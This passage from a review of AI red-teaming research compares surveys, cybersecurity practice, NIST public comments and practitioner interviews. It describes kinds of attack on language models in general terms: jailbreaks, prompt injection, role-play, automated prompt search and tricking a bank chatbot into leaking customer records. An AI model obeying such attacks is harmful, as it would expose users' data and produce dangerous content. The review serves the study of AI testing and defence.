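Two other reviews cover some of the same topics with different rules. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2025), by Lin, Mu and colleagues, surveys attacks on generative models and defences against them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari of the technology company Infosys, concentrates on automated testing.

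| Review | Sample | What the reviewers included | How they sorted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues | 104 papers | Work on red teaming and jailbreaking, plus papers they knew or found through references | By risk and by approach |
| Lin and colleagues | 129 papers | Prompt attacks on language models and on models that also take images, with related benchmarks, defences and applications | By the model ability that an attack exploits |
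| Srivastava and colleagues | 4,340 records after filtering | Open-access computer science papers in English from 2022 to 2025 that matched any of 19 search terms | By nine overlapping groups of keywords |

Lin and colleagues separate terms that Feffer and colleagues group together. They define red teaming as a controlled process, typically run by a model's developer, that simulates malicious scenarios to find weaknesses. A red team's methods may include jailbreaks, prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input to divert it from its task) and adversarial attacks (altering the input to cause a wrong result). By this definition, an academic who publishes a new jailbreak has supplied a tool for red teaming but hasn't necessarily done any red teaming. However, Lin and colleagues don't keep to this distinction in their chart of "red teaming papers", which counts new attacks, defences,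 benchmarks and other surveys.

The monthly figures in that chart, which runs to March 2024, total 288 papers, more than twice the 129 that Lin and colleagues say they surveyed. February 2024 alone has 57. The literature is growing so fast that two reviewers with identical rules could end up with noticeably different samples if one searched a few months later.

The reviews also group the same studies differently. Feffer and colleagues put Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study under manual testing and DeepMind's Gopher test under manual testing aided by AI. The paper list in the earlier version of Lin and colleagues' survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), puts both under "attack" because it groups papers by what they contribute.

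Lin and colleagues group attacks by the model ability that makes them possible. Some attacks exploit a model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives, and others exploit its training to follow instructions. A third group relies on its ability to apply skills in new settings, including other languages. The last group changes the model directly, through its parameters, internal activity or settings. Lin and colleagues would therefore separate an attack through a less common language from an attack on a model's internal activity, although Feffer and colleagues count both as attacks on a chosen component.

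The reviews also differ on automation. Lin and colleagues describe all automated red teaming as a search with three parts: the prompts a program could try, the result it is looking for, and how it moves from one prompt to the next. This removes much of the boundary between the 14 papers Feffer and colleagues classify as algorithmic search and the 42 they classify as AI-aided testing, since a model that writes thousands of questions to find a few that cause trouble is also searching.

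Lin and colleagues found that researchers classify risks in at least five ways: by developers' usage policies, type of harm, the people or groups affected, subject area or situation of use. One of the most detailed schemes they describe lists 61 specific harms. They add that a single malicious prompt can fall into several categories.

These schemes serve different purposes, so their differences alone don't show that the field is in disorder. An engineer looking for untested kinds of attack would get more from Lin and colleagues' list of model abilities, whereas someone planning an exercise might prefer Feffer and colleagues' approaches, which show whether the work needs people, AI models or access to a system's components. But because the schemes differ, readers can't use a count from one review to check a count from another.

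### A very broad search

Srivastava and colleagues' sample is by far the largest but the least useful for judging what people mean by red teaming. A paper needed to match only one of their 19 search terms, which included "automated" and "algorithmic", words that appear in computer science papers on almost any subject. Google Scholar alone returned 1.25 million results, and the reviewers kept 843 of them.

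The review clearly included unrelated work. The most prominent datasets were image collections, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that students often use to learn machine learning. The reviewers say these image collections have no direct connection with red teaming. Benchmarks for testing the safety of language models appeared only rarely.

The review reports 376 publications on automated red teaming in 2022, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. An unknown share of these are about other topics, which undermines its account of the field's growth. The review also kept exactly 500 or 1,000 records from three of the five databases, which suggests that the totals partly reflect these cutoffs.

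The keyword counts have a similar weakness. Automation has 1,224 matches, second only to evaluation and frameworks with 1,264, but the reviewers concede that many of its matches arose because "automated" was one of the search terms. Disguised prompts, role-play and invented personas together have only 25 matches, so they could appear to be a minor interest, although Lin and colleagues treat role-play as a standard example of how people attack language models.

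Srivastava and colleagues report that they wanted to use data from arXiv but could not. They saw both a drawback and a benefit in this, because arXiv hosts most of the articles but does not peer-review them. Their discussion still depends heavily on arXiv preprints, which make up more than 25 of the 65 references. Because the field moves quickly, leaving preprints out of the search excludes much of the current work, which the reviewers evidently needed to describe the subject.

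Their definition of algorithmic red teaming is much clearer than their sample. Under the definition, one AI model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the replies. DeepMind's test of Gopher fits this definition well, but the manual exercises that make up about a fifth of Feffer and colleagues' papers fall outside it.

Srivastava and colleagues also describe the red teaming of generative AI as fragmented and short of standard methods. They take this point from a 2025 report by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which reviewed the literature on both AI and cybersecurity red teaming. The report's lead author, Anusha Sinha, is also the second author of Feffer and colleagues' 104-paper review, so the agreement between Srivastava and Feffer is not fully independent.

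## The AI literature compared with cybersecurity red teaming

The Software Engineering Institute's 2025 report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, compares research on AI red teaming with research from the older field of cybersecurity. It covers 99 papers on AI and 69 on cybersecurity, and records which stages of a test each paper mentioned. Including the cybersecurity papers lets critics compare AI exercises with a more settled practice as well as with one another.

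The position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) builds on the review, summarising its results and arguing that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. Six of the review's seven authors also worked on this paper.

### The stages of an engagement

Cybersecurity red teams call a test for a particular client an engagement, and they work through it in stages. Specialists divide and name the stages in different ways, but the order is roughly the same. Suppose a bank that has a customer-service chatbot hires a red team:

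1. **Pre-engagement:** The bank and the team agree on the rules of engagement and choose an adversary to imitate, such as a gang that wants customers' account details.
2. **Reconnaissance:** The team collects information about the bank, such as the names of its staff and the company that supplied the chatbot.
3. **Scanning:** The team probes the bank's network to see which machines respond and what software they run.
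4. **Vulnerability analysis:** The team works out which weaknesses an attacker could use and which of them lead towards the account details.
5. **Exploitation:** The team uses a weakness to get in. It might break into an out-of-date web server, which is cyber exploitation, or trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's records, which is exploitation of an AI component.
6. **Post-exploitation:** The team finds out how far it can go from there and whether anyone notices.
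7. **Reporting:** The team tells the bank what it did and what needs fixing.

According to Sinha and colleagues, none of the 99 AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or cyber exploitation. All 99 described a team exploiting an AI component, which none of the 69 cybersecurity papers did.

Real attackers would target the bank's chatbot or its web server, whichever was easier. If both groups tested the bank the way these papers describe, the AI researchers would start by prompting the chatbot, and the cybersecurity team would attack the web server and might ignore the chatbot.

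*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, the security company Adversa AI's summary of the review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct attacks through prompts, and that 8 reported responsible disclosure, meaning that the researchers told the developer about the weakness. These figures are less reliable than those in the review itself, because the company mixes the review's findings with its own advice to customers. Elsewhere in the summary, it also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85 per cent, which doesn't match 93 out of 99.

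### What research papers leave out

As with the companies' public reports, an omission from a research paper doesn't prove that testers skipped a step. Someone who discovers a new jailbreak writes about how it works and how often it succeeds, and usually has no client to agree rules with or network to scan. A security researcher who publishes a new processor flaw leaves out the same stages, but that isn't evidence that cybersecurity red teams skip them. A fairer comparison would match AI attack papers with security papers about new attacks, and reports of AI engagements with reports of cybersecurity engagements.

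Some AI red teams do plan. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise began with a threat model. Microsoft's red team uses a standard way of describing threats to guide its operations, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team says it tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems as well as test the model. This is the team's own account, but it shows that a count of research papers can miss practices that exist in industry.

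*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study from Syracuse University, also identifies a gap in the literature. It says that earlier research mainly addressed technical aspects of red teaming, and it examines organisational factors that make red teaming less effective in practice. If this is right, research papers are a particularly poor guide to planning and follow-up, which are largely organisational work.

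The finding about cybersecurity papers has a similar limit. Google Cloud says that the red teams at Mandiant, its security business, test AI systems, so some cybersecurity teams attack AI components. Reviewers might easily class a paper about such a test as AI red teaming, so the count of zero may partly reflect how they divided the literature. Older papers would also rarely describe such tests, because red teams had few AI components to attack before AI products became common.

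Sinha and colleagues are not always careful about this distinction. They first say that AI red teams "do not report" the four stages, which is what the counts show. Later they cite the same counts when they say that AI red teams often fail to do serious threat modelling, a claim that would need evidence from actual engagements.

A researcher without a client can't agree on rules of engagement, but can still explain in a sentence or two who would use an attack and why. Omitting this explanation matters because readers then can't tell how much danger the attack poses.

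### Why rules, adversaries and disclosure matter

Rules of engagement determine what the team looks for and how, so they affect what a test finds. They also help prevent accidental damage to a working service. In the scheme that Sinha and colleagues propose, the host organisation defines the scope, protects good-faith testers from legal action and lets them publish after a grace period. The red team keeps within the agreed limits and reports what it finds. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith security research. An outsider who does a red team's job by trying to make a chatbot misbehave may therefore break the company's terms.

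Defining the adversary explicitly helps a team decide how to spend its limited time. Cybersecurity teams base their threat models partly on records of real attacks, then try what the attacker would probably try. Without this step, a successful attack can be hard to interpret. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to pick a lock means little if the same explanation is on the first page of a web search. Sinha and colleagues repeat criticisms that jailbreak researchers ignore these easier routes and pursue small gains in attack success rate instead of asking what harm would follow.

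A team's tools can cause the same problem. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team that brings lockpicks to a bank. The lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they may make employees suspicious and spoil any attempt by the team to talk its way in. If the tools don't suit the risks that matter most to the bank, the test may leave it with a false sense of security.

Records of past attacks are less useful for some of the gravest AI risks. For example, a team testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has few real cases to copy. Sinha and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need speculative threat models to discover new techniques, but want these threat models to be thorough and realistic.

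In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a weakness reports it to those who can fix it, then waits to publish so that they have a chance to fix it before attackers learn about it. The process has to reach everyone whose systems have the same weakness. OpenAI fixed the leak of training data that Nasr and colleagues had found in ChatGPT, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

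Some researchers publish without first coordinating with the model's developer. In 2026 the security firm Dreadnode published a paper on an AI agent that carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The paper reproduced some of the model's harmful replies word for word, including steps for making chemicals. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda said he had not coordinated with Meta before publication, and that the work was mainly for awareness and research.

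However, disclosure may achieve less for AI than for ordinary software. Delaying publication of a flaw is useful only if someone can act on it in the meantime. A software company can often repair a flaw with a small change to its code, but many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a model misidentify them. Developers also can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

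Sinha and colleagues respond that cybersecurity also has unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Specialists deal with such flaws by blocking known attacks, making other attacks harder to carry out, and adding further layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods that involve more organisations. They also suggest that testers record an unfixable weakness as a general class and report each specific form of it as a separate vulnerability.

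### A branch of cybersecurity or a separate field

The main argument for joining the two fields is that an AI product usually consists of one or more models surrounded by a lot of ordinary software, and attackers look for the weakest point in either. A red team that tests only the model or only the software therefore imitates an attacker poorly.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that it would be cheaper and faster to extend cybersecurity's methods, tools, legal arrangements and disclosure procedures, which took decades to develop, than to start again. The field has adapted before, to the internet, cloud computing and household devices that go online.

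They expect cybersecurity teams to change as well. A team testing whether a model helps with weapons would need chemists or virologists, and one testing for psychological harm would need psychologists. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the team would also have to design tests that account for random variation. Testers who read disturbing output would need protection and support.

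People who want AI testing to join an older discipline don't all choose the same one. Spring and Bawa, of CISA, also want AI evaluators to build on existing work and avoid "reinventing the wheel", but they mean work in software testing in general, which is broader than cybersecurity red teaming and has more than forty years of experience behind it.

Three of the position paper's seven authors work at the Software Engineering Institute, which already does the kind of work they want cybersecurity bodies to take on. The institute published a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure in 2017 and later set up a team to respond to AI security incidents, as reported in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023). It therefore has an interest in the paper's argument, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

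According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents believe that AI is fundamentally different from other software. These opponents want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI weaknesses, and separate bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) with different rules. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a technology that is still changing quickly.

Other writers object more to relying on cybersecurity's methods alone. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* argues that traditional red teaming, as security professionals understand it, is inadequate for AI, which requires a wider range of techniques and skills. Bajema similarly wants several strategies for the most advanced models. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* describes a report that calls for public involvement and attention to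 power differences, as well as technical stress tests.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI and other software are the same in kind, even if the systems are not, because an attacker takes the easiest route through either. They also point out that safe components can become unsafe when combined, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding the right controls. Only a test of the whole system would reveal either effect.

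This argument is convincing against testing a model and its surrounding software separately. It is a weaker argument against separate institutions, because a company could test everything together and still report weaknesses in its model to a specialist AI centre.

The reply also barely covers harms that need no attacker. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect, nobody is looking for the easiest way into the system, so imitating an intruder won't help find the problem. Sinha and colleagues include social harms among the risks red teams should consider, but they also call imitating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming. They don't explain whether a test for this sort of bias would count as red teaming.

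The two sides agree more on technique than their conclusions suggest. The Cipher Brief calls for broader skills in AI testing, and Sinha and colleagues want cybersecurity teams to acquire them. They still disagree about which organisations should set the rules and handle disclosure, and about whether red teaming must always involve an adversary.

### From whole systems to models

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Subhabrata Majumdar, Brian Pendleton and Abhishek Gupta take the opposite position on adversaries. They agree that AI testers concentrate too much on models and should learn from cybersecurity, but they criticize cybersecurity for making red teaming purely adversarial. They see red teaming as a way for people with different expertise to question a plan and find out what could make it fail.

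Majumdar and his co-authors propose red teaming at two levels. Testers look for flaws in the model, while a mixed team examines the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, it might ask whether users will trust the system too much, or whether the planned monitoring would work. Majumdar and his co-authors criticise AI companies for testing only after they have built something.

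Under the proposal, red teams would catch problems that they can't find through prompts, such as a decision to use AI for a job it can't do safely. But the proposal would also broaden the term "red teaming" even further, to include questioning a project's purpose, data and eventual retirement, which is hard to distinguish from careful management. Much of this work would not be red teaming by Sinha and colleagues' definition, because nobody imitates an adversary.

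The claim that testing has narrowed to models also has exceptions, such as Microsoft's test of Bing Chat. Majumdar and his co-authors support the claim mainly by citing other critics, and the institute's review is better evidence for it, at least about research papers.

Staff at the Software Engineering Institute have since tried a system-level approach. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame they held in which AI helps one person supervise a swarm of drones guarding a military base. They held it to address two criticisms from the institute's review, that testers of generative AI focus on the model instead of the system and that they don't connect their attacks to real-world harm.

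The red and blue teams used versions of STPA-Sec, a method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission. The teams then worked backwards to the unsafe actions that could lead to those losses and the attacks that could cause those actions. Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team also missed one hazard that the red team identified, a drone that nobody can control.

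The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, intruders created ambiguous signals away from their planned entry point, because a drone would automatically leave its route to investigate. The drone behaved as its designers intended, so a test of whether its vision model recognised objects correctly could have missed the problem. Another plan, to disguise the intruders as friendly troops, failed because the base used identification tags. The teams couldn't settle whether patterned patches would hide intruders from the vision model, and concluded that this needed a practical test.

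Walsh and colleagues say the method leads red teams to consider the whole system. The examples support this, but the wargame covered only one scenario and had no comparison team working without STPA-Sec, so it can't show how many of the 21 attacks the red team would have thought of anyway.

Guidance for AI testers has begun to include more of the stages that the 99 papers left out. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (listing the points an attacker could reach), exploitation, persistence (keeping access after getting in), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers applications and AI agents as well as models.

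## What practitioners say in public comments and interviews

On 21 December 2023, NIST asked the public for advice on its duties under President Biden's executive order, which included writing guidelines for red-teaming tests. Comments were due by 2 February 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). The comments and two interview studies published in 2025 largely record the views of people who run AI red-teaming exercises, sell them or want to regulate them. These people can explain choices that company reports and research papers leave out, but many also have a stake in how others define the practice.

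### Who wrote to NIST

NIST lists more than 240 comments, 13 of them anonymous. Commenters included AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the American Bankers Association, Greenpeace, a nurses' union, music industry groups and a coalition of 20 US states.

Feffer and colleagues analysed the comments in an appendix to their review. Individuals and civil society organisations sent the most, companies also sent many, and academic groups and government agencies sent the fewest. Individuals wrote mainly about data rights, and some were angry that companies had trained models on artists' work without consent. Small companies often sent what the reviewers call "sales pitches", while larger ones recommended regulations and described their own testing. HackerOne's *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) describes the security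 company as a provider of "continual adversarial testing", which it could sell more of if the government required red teaming.

The reviewers mistakenly list the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, which both lobby for businesses, as examples of government agencies. If the counts classify these groups the same way, they understate how many comments represented business interests.

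Many comments were not mainly about red teaming, because NIST had also asked about labelling AI-generated content and about technical standards. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), for example, covered three topics, one of which was evaluating and auditing AI. Feffer and colleagues don't report how many commenters discussed red teaming or made each request. They use words such as "many" and "often", which give only a rough idea of how common a view was.

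### Requests for a definition

Many companies and civil society organisations told NIST that the order defined red teaming too vaguely. Google wrote that the term is "often used as a catch-all" for AI safety testing, and called this "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted global standards and matching definitions.

Google had a practical interest in the definition, since a narrower one could have meant fewer results to report to the government under the order. But civil society groups, which generally wanted more outside oversight, also complained about the definition, so self-interest can't fully explain the agreement. A more ordinary reason is that NIST had asked for help writing guidelines, and people who respond to such a request are likely to say that guidelines are needed.

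Commenters agreed less about what the definition should be. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, referred NIST to a blog post in which it said that red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language, unlike the adversarial prompts in machine-learning research. That description would exclude some of the algorithmic searches in the research papers, because a program that keeps altering a prompt may end up with a nonsensical string that works. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research and testing, instead emphasised the difference between testing for security and testing for other purposes, according to Mitchell (2024) in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*.

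Replacing "red teaming" with another word might not help much. In *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, a group of academics led by Gruetzemacher (2024) described the popular alternative "evals" as an umbrella term too.

OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association were among those who asked NIST to separate tests of models from tests of systems. A system test also covers the parts around the model, such as the data infrastructure and user interface. OpenAI said a company might need both. For example, it would test ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

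Others wanted practical help or more freedom. Meta suggested that NIST collect examples of good red teaming. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobbying group, asked in *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11* for guidance specific to each industry and based on risk, and warned that businesses differ too much in size and resources for a single framework. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, called red teaming critical but said its members also used other techniques.

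NIST stated in the Federal Register (2024) that the comments had informed three of its draft publications. NIST's current glossary entry is still less precise than commenters asked for, and is even broader than the order's definition. NIST has since asked for advice on securing AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts over 80 substantive replies, and its first takeaway is that NIST should extend its existing approach instead of building a new one.

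### The dispute over outside testers

Companies and civil society groups disagreed about when developers should let outsiders test their models. Google asked for "flexible" guidelines and said NIST should require or recommend external red teaming only where it was necessary and technologically feasible. It didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Google also thought developers need not publish many of the weaknesses they found, unless users had to act or an attacker had already exploited the weakness and affected users. Intel wanted companies to start with technical AI experts and professional red teamers, then add specialists in other subjects as needed, to keep costs manageable.

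Mozilla called for independent red teaming and audits, and for tools to help outside teams carry them out. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe risks from AI, wanted teams to include experienced jailbreakers, subject specialists and people who resemble a system's expected users. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the research organisation IAPS, recommends that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to test properly. *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers subject their models to external scrutiny.

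Mozilla doesn't appear in NIST's list of comments. Feffer and colleagues collected comments from the government's online docket, which may include some missing from that list.

Feffer and colleagues accuse many technology companies of having "deflected their responsibilities" for external testing. That is too harsh given some of their evidence. Intel's advice is about which skills to bring in first, and the professional red teamers it mentions could be outside contractors. The Center for AI Safety also wanted experienced jailbreakers on the team. Google objected to a general requirement, not to outside testers altogether.

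There may be little disagreement about whether to use external red teams. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should commission them before deploying powerful models. The argument is over who decides when outsiders come in, what they can examine and whether they can publish the results. Google's proposal would leave most of these decisions to the developer.

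### Two interview studies

Organisations often clear their public comments to government agencies with lawyers. Interviewers can ask individual testers what they do at work, and can promise not to name them.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), the report described by Digital Government Hub, draws on 26 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. The interviewees included practitioners and people who had taken part in public events, and most appear under invented names. The report is by Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at two nonprofits: Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). They began by observing the 2023 DEF CON exercise, which ARVA had helped to host, and also followed two other public efforts and reviewed the literature.

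Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. They used two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic and looked for patterns. Of the 15 main participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming companies and two took part in government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

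### What practitioners think red teaming is for

The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed turned to red teaming partly because their other tests didn't suit generative AI. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything and use it for jobs its developers never considered. Developers also don't know everything in the data a model learned from. Because a language model receives instructions and user input in the same form, anyone who can use it can attack it. Jasmine, who works on AI safety at a company, said red teaming makes up for the lack of "very good evaluation right now".

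Her answer helps explain how the term became so broad. If companies use red teaming to test whatever benchmarks miss, the term will cover many different activities.

Some interviewees wanted to stop this expansion. Will complained that much of what people call red teaming only looks for "normal things" that a company should have checked before release. He thought ordinary risk assessment should cover those, and red teams should look for problems nobody had considered. Emily, who also works on AI safety in industry, defined red teaming more broadly, as an attempt, often interactive, to find cases where a person would say "this shouldn't have happened". Her definition could include a routine check that finds a known fault, which Will's would exclude.

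Practitioners also disagreed about the adversary in red teaming. Sarah, an expert on AI safety evaluations, defined red teaming as a search for failures through adversarial testing. Sam disliked using the term for tests of offensive content because it casts "our users as the adversary". Paras said testers behave like adversarial users, not normal ones.

If a company's testers get a harmful answer in 30 of 100 conversations, the company learns that determined people can get harmful answers from its model, but it can't infer that 30 per cent of its customers' conversations will contain them. Singh and colleagues similarly say that red-teaming datasets may not show how often a model breaks its rules, or refuses harmless requests, in normal use.

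Most of the practitioners thought red teaming worked best late in development, after other checks and before release. Philip, a policy expert, considered this especially important when a developer lets people download a model, because the developer can't recall the copies if someone later finds a dangerous capability. David, an expert on auditing algorithms, was less satisfied with testing before release and wanted a second stage afterward, in which researchers would study how the product affected real users.

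Jasmine's team red-teamed only major releases, because a full exercise for every minor update would be expensive and slow down experiments. OpenAI, however, had told NIST that it would retest ChatGPT even when only the interface changed. Two companies could therefore both claim to red-team their products before release but have quite different rules about which changes require a new test.

### Who should do the testing

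Singh and colleagues interviewed Zhì, an expert on AI governance, who thought companies and event organisers undervalued people with training in testing. He described the testers they recruited as "literally people you pick off the street" or people with expertise in other subjects, and asked why anyone should trust their results.

Grace, who audits algorithms, thought experts like her might be the wrong people to test chatbots. In computer security, she said, a tester needs a hacker's skills because hackers are the threat. Anyone can use a chatbot, so testers should resemble its users. For example, a community college student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got an answer with nothing specific about the town. Someone who didn't know the place would be less likely to think of the question or notice the problem.

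Roxana, a doctor who also works on machine learning, had read many papers about models that did well on questions from the US medical licensing examination. She said the questions don't really reflect medical practice, and that experts in the subject know where a model could help and where it would fail.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different faults. Zhì's professionals would be better at finding a security hole, Roxana at noticing bad medical advice, and the student at finding gaps in what a model knows about her town. Choosing between them becomes difficult when an organiser can afford only one kind of tester. David asked how anyone could know that a set of experts would cover all the issues worth worrying about.

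Outside testers aren't always free to speak either, because developers often pay them under contract and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Singh and colleagues found that these testers often chose not to discuss a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because doing so might prevent them from speaking or writing about it publicly later. An agreement meant to let a company share unfinished work safely can therefore keep the company from hearing about a problem. Philip suggested that governments and charitable foundations pay some testers, to avoid the conflict of interest that developer funding creates.

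The comments to NIST mostly concern whether outsiders take part, but these accounts suggest that the terms of their contracts matter as much.

### One name, several jobs

Ren and colleagues asked participants to describe red teaming and their own daily work. Six of the answers show how much the job could vary.

| Participant | Work described as red teaming or part of it |
|---|---|
| Tester at an outsourcing company | Imitate hackers to find flaws in networks and systems |
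| Tester at a technology company | Study new threats, simulate attacks, see how systems and users react, and suggest fixes |
| Tester at a social media company | Check an automatic commenting system for assigned keywords |
| Engineer on a virtual clothing and make-up app | Flood the app with requests and tricky questions, and try it on a weak network connection |
| University researcher | Use search algorithms to generate attacking prompts |
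| Risk management expert on a government project | Try to make a chatbot produce terms from a restricted list |

The outsourced tester's job is close to traditional security testing. The risk expert compared his job to that of content moderators, who remove harmful material from websites. Most of the engineer's tasks would be familiar to anyone who tests ordinary software. She recalled being under pressure because early results didn't meet Apple's App Store standards.

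Some of this variety comes from how Ren and colleagues chose their participants. When screening people, they counted moderating harmful content as red-teaming, so it isn't surprising that some participants described something like moderation. Feffer and colleagues similarly widened their sample of papers by searching for "jailbreak". But the recruitment criteria don't explain the engineer's network tests, or the difference between imitating hackers and checking a list of words.

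Red teams in cybersecurity usually work against a separate blue team that defends the system. Several people in the study did both jobs. The tester at the technology company might attack a system, report on the attack and recommend improvements to the relevant departments. This can save money and speed up repairs, but the tester may also have to help solve every problem he finds.

### How employers shape the test

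Employers sometimes limited what testers could find by restricting what they looked for. At the social media company, each member of a four-person team had a set of keywords to monitor. The tester said the team's discussions stayed within those words and had no broader goal. The risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion. A test built on such a list may be thorough, but it will miss harmful answers that use none of the terms.

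An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company didn't need to be the safest because safety violations were common in the industry. She said it planned to be the second least compliant, which would keep regulators away without making the product worse for customers. University researchers told Ren and colleagues that they reported problems directly to regulators, which the companies largely avoided doing.

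Testing usually took place after developers had built the software, and occasionally just before release. A serious finding at that point could delay the product or force the company to redesign it. One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another said his team had got into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. The managers had at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might be useful for social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

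Red teams also had less money and authority than the people whose work they tested. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, but the teams in their own data range from 4 to 50 people. Eleven of the 15 main participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One small team partly compensated for its size by using ChatGPT to generate many versions of pieces of misinformation, which it then fed to the system under test.

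The e-commerce engineer said men had originally checked AI-generated pornography at her company. Several found it distressing and moved or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

Working inside a company could also narrow a tester's ideas. One researcher said that people who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, so they try attacks the model is already defended against. This supports using outsiders, up to a point. Singh and colleagues heard that testers who know a system too well become complacent, but that those who know too little about it don't know where to begin.

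### How far to trust these accounts

Public comments are most useful where people with opposing interests agree. For example, companies and civil society groups both thought the official definition was vague. Comments are much weaker evidence of what an organisation does, because nobody checks them. When Google describes its own red team to NIST, it is also trying to influence the rules.

The interviewees had less to gain, but there were only 43 of them across the two studies, and they had agreed to take part. Singh and colleagues quote interviews from the second half of 2023, soon after the first DEF CON exercise, when many practices were new. They studied public events, and one of their two organisations had helped to run the largest, so they were likely to meet people who believed in public participation. The other organisation had given NIST its views in Data & Society's *Response to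 Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024). Everyone in the study by Ren and colleagues worked in China, where the government had helped to write one of the keyword lists. Most were in their twenties and had limited experience. The interviews in both studies show that these problems occur, but not how common they are at American laboratories or even at other Chinese companies.

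The interviews confirm much of what the documents suggested. People in similar jobs meant different things by "red teaming", and some of them knew it and argued about it. The interviews also reveal causes that don't appear in public reports. Two exercises may differ because they have different purposes, which is reasonable, but they may also differ because one manager handed out a keyword list or told the testers to go easy. A shared professional standard would normally rule out at least the instruction to go easy.

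The interviews soften the criticism in one respect. Singh and colleagues found that most exercises follow four broad steps: organisers gather a group of people, give them access to a system, ask them to make it misbehave and analyse the results. Testers in both studies also placed the work near the end of development. This outline is common but very loose, and would also roughly describe a publisher who sends a manuscript to several readers, asks them to look for mistakes and goes through their notes.

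The story of the boss who wanted the blue team to win is a clearer example of security theater than anything in the six public exercises. A client who saw only the result would believe the system had withstood a real attack. But the story comes from one tester, and Ren and colleagues don't give the boss's side. The tester who broke into the weather system also said his managers wanted the blue team to win. Both men worked for outsourcing companies and talked about false weather warnings, so they may have been describing the same project.

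## How instructions vary, and an experiment on their effect

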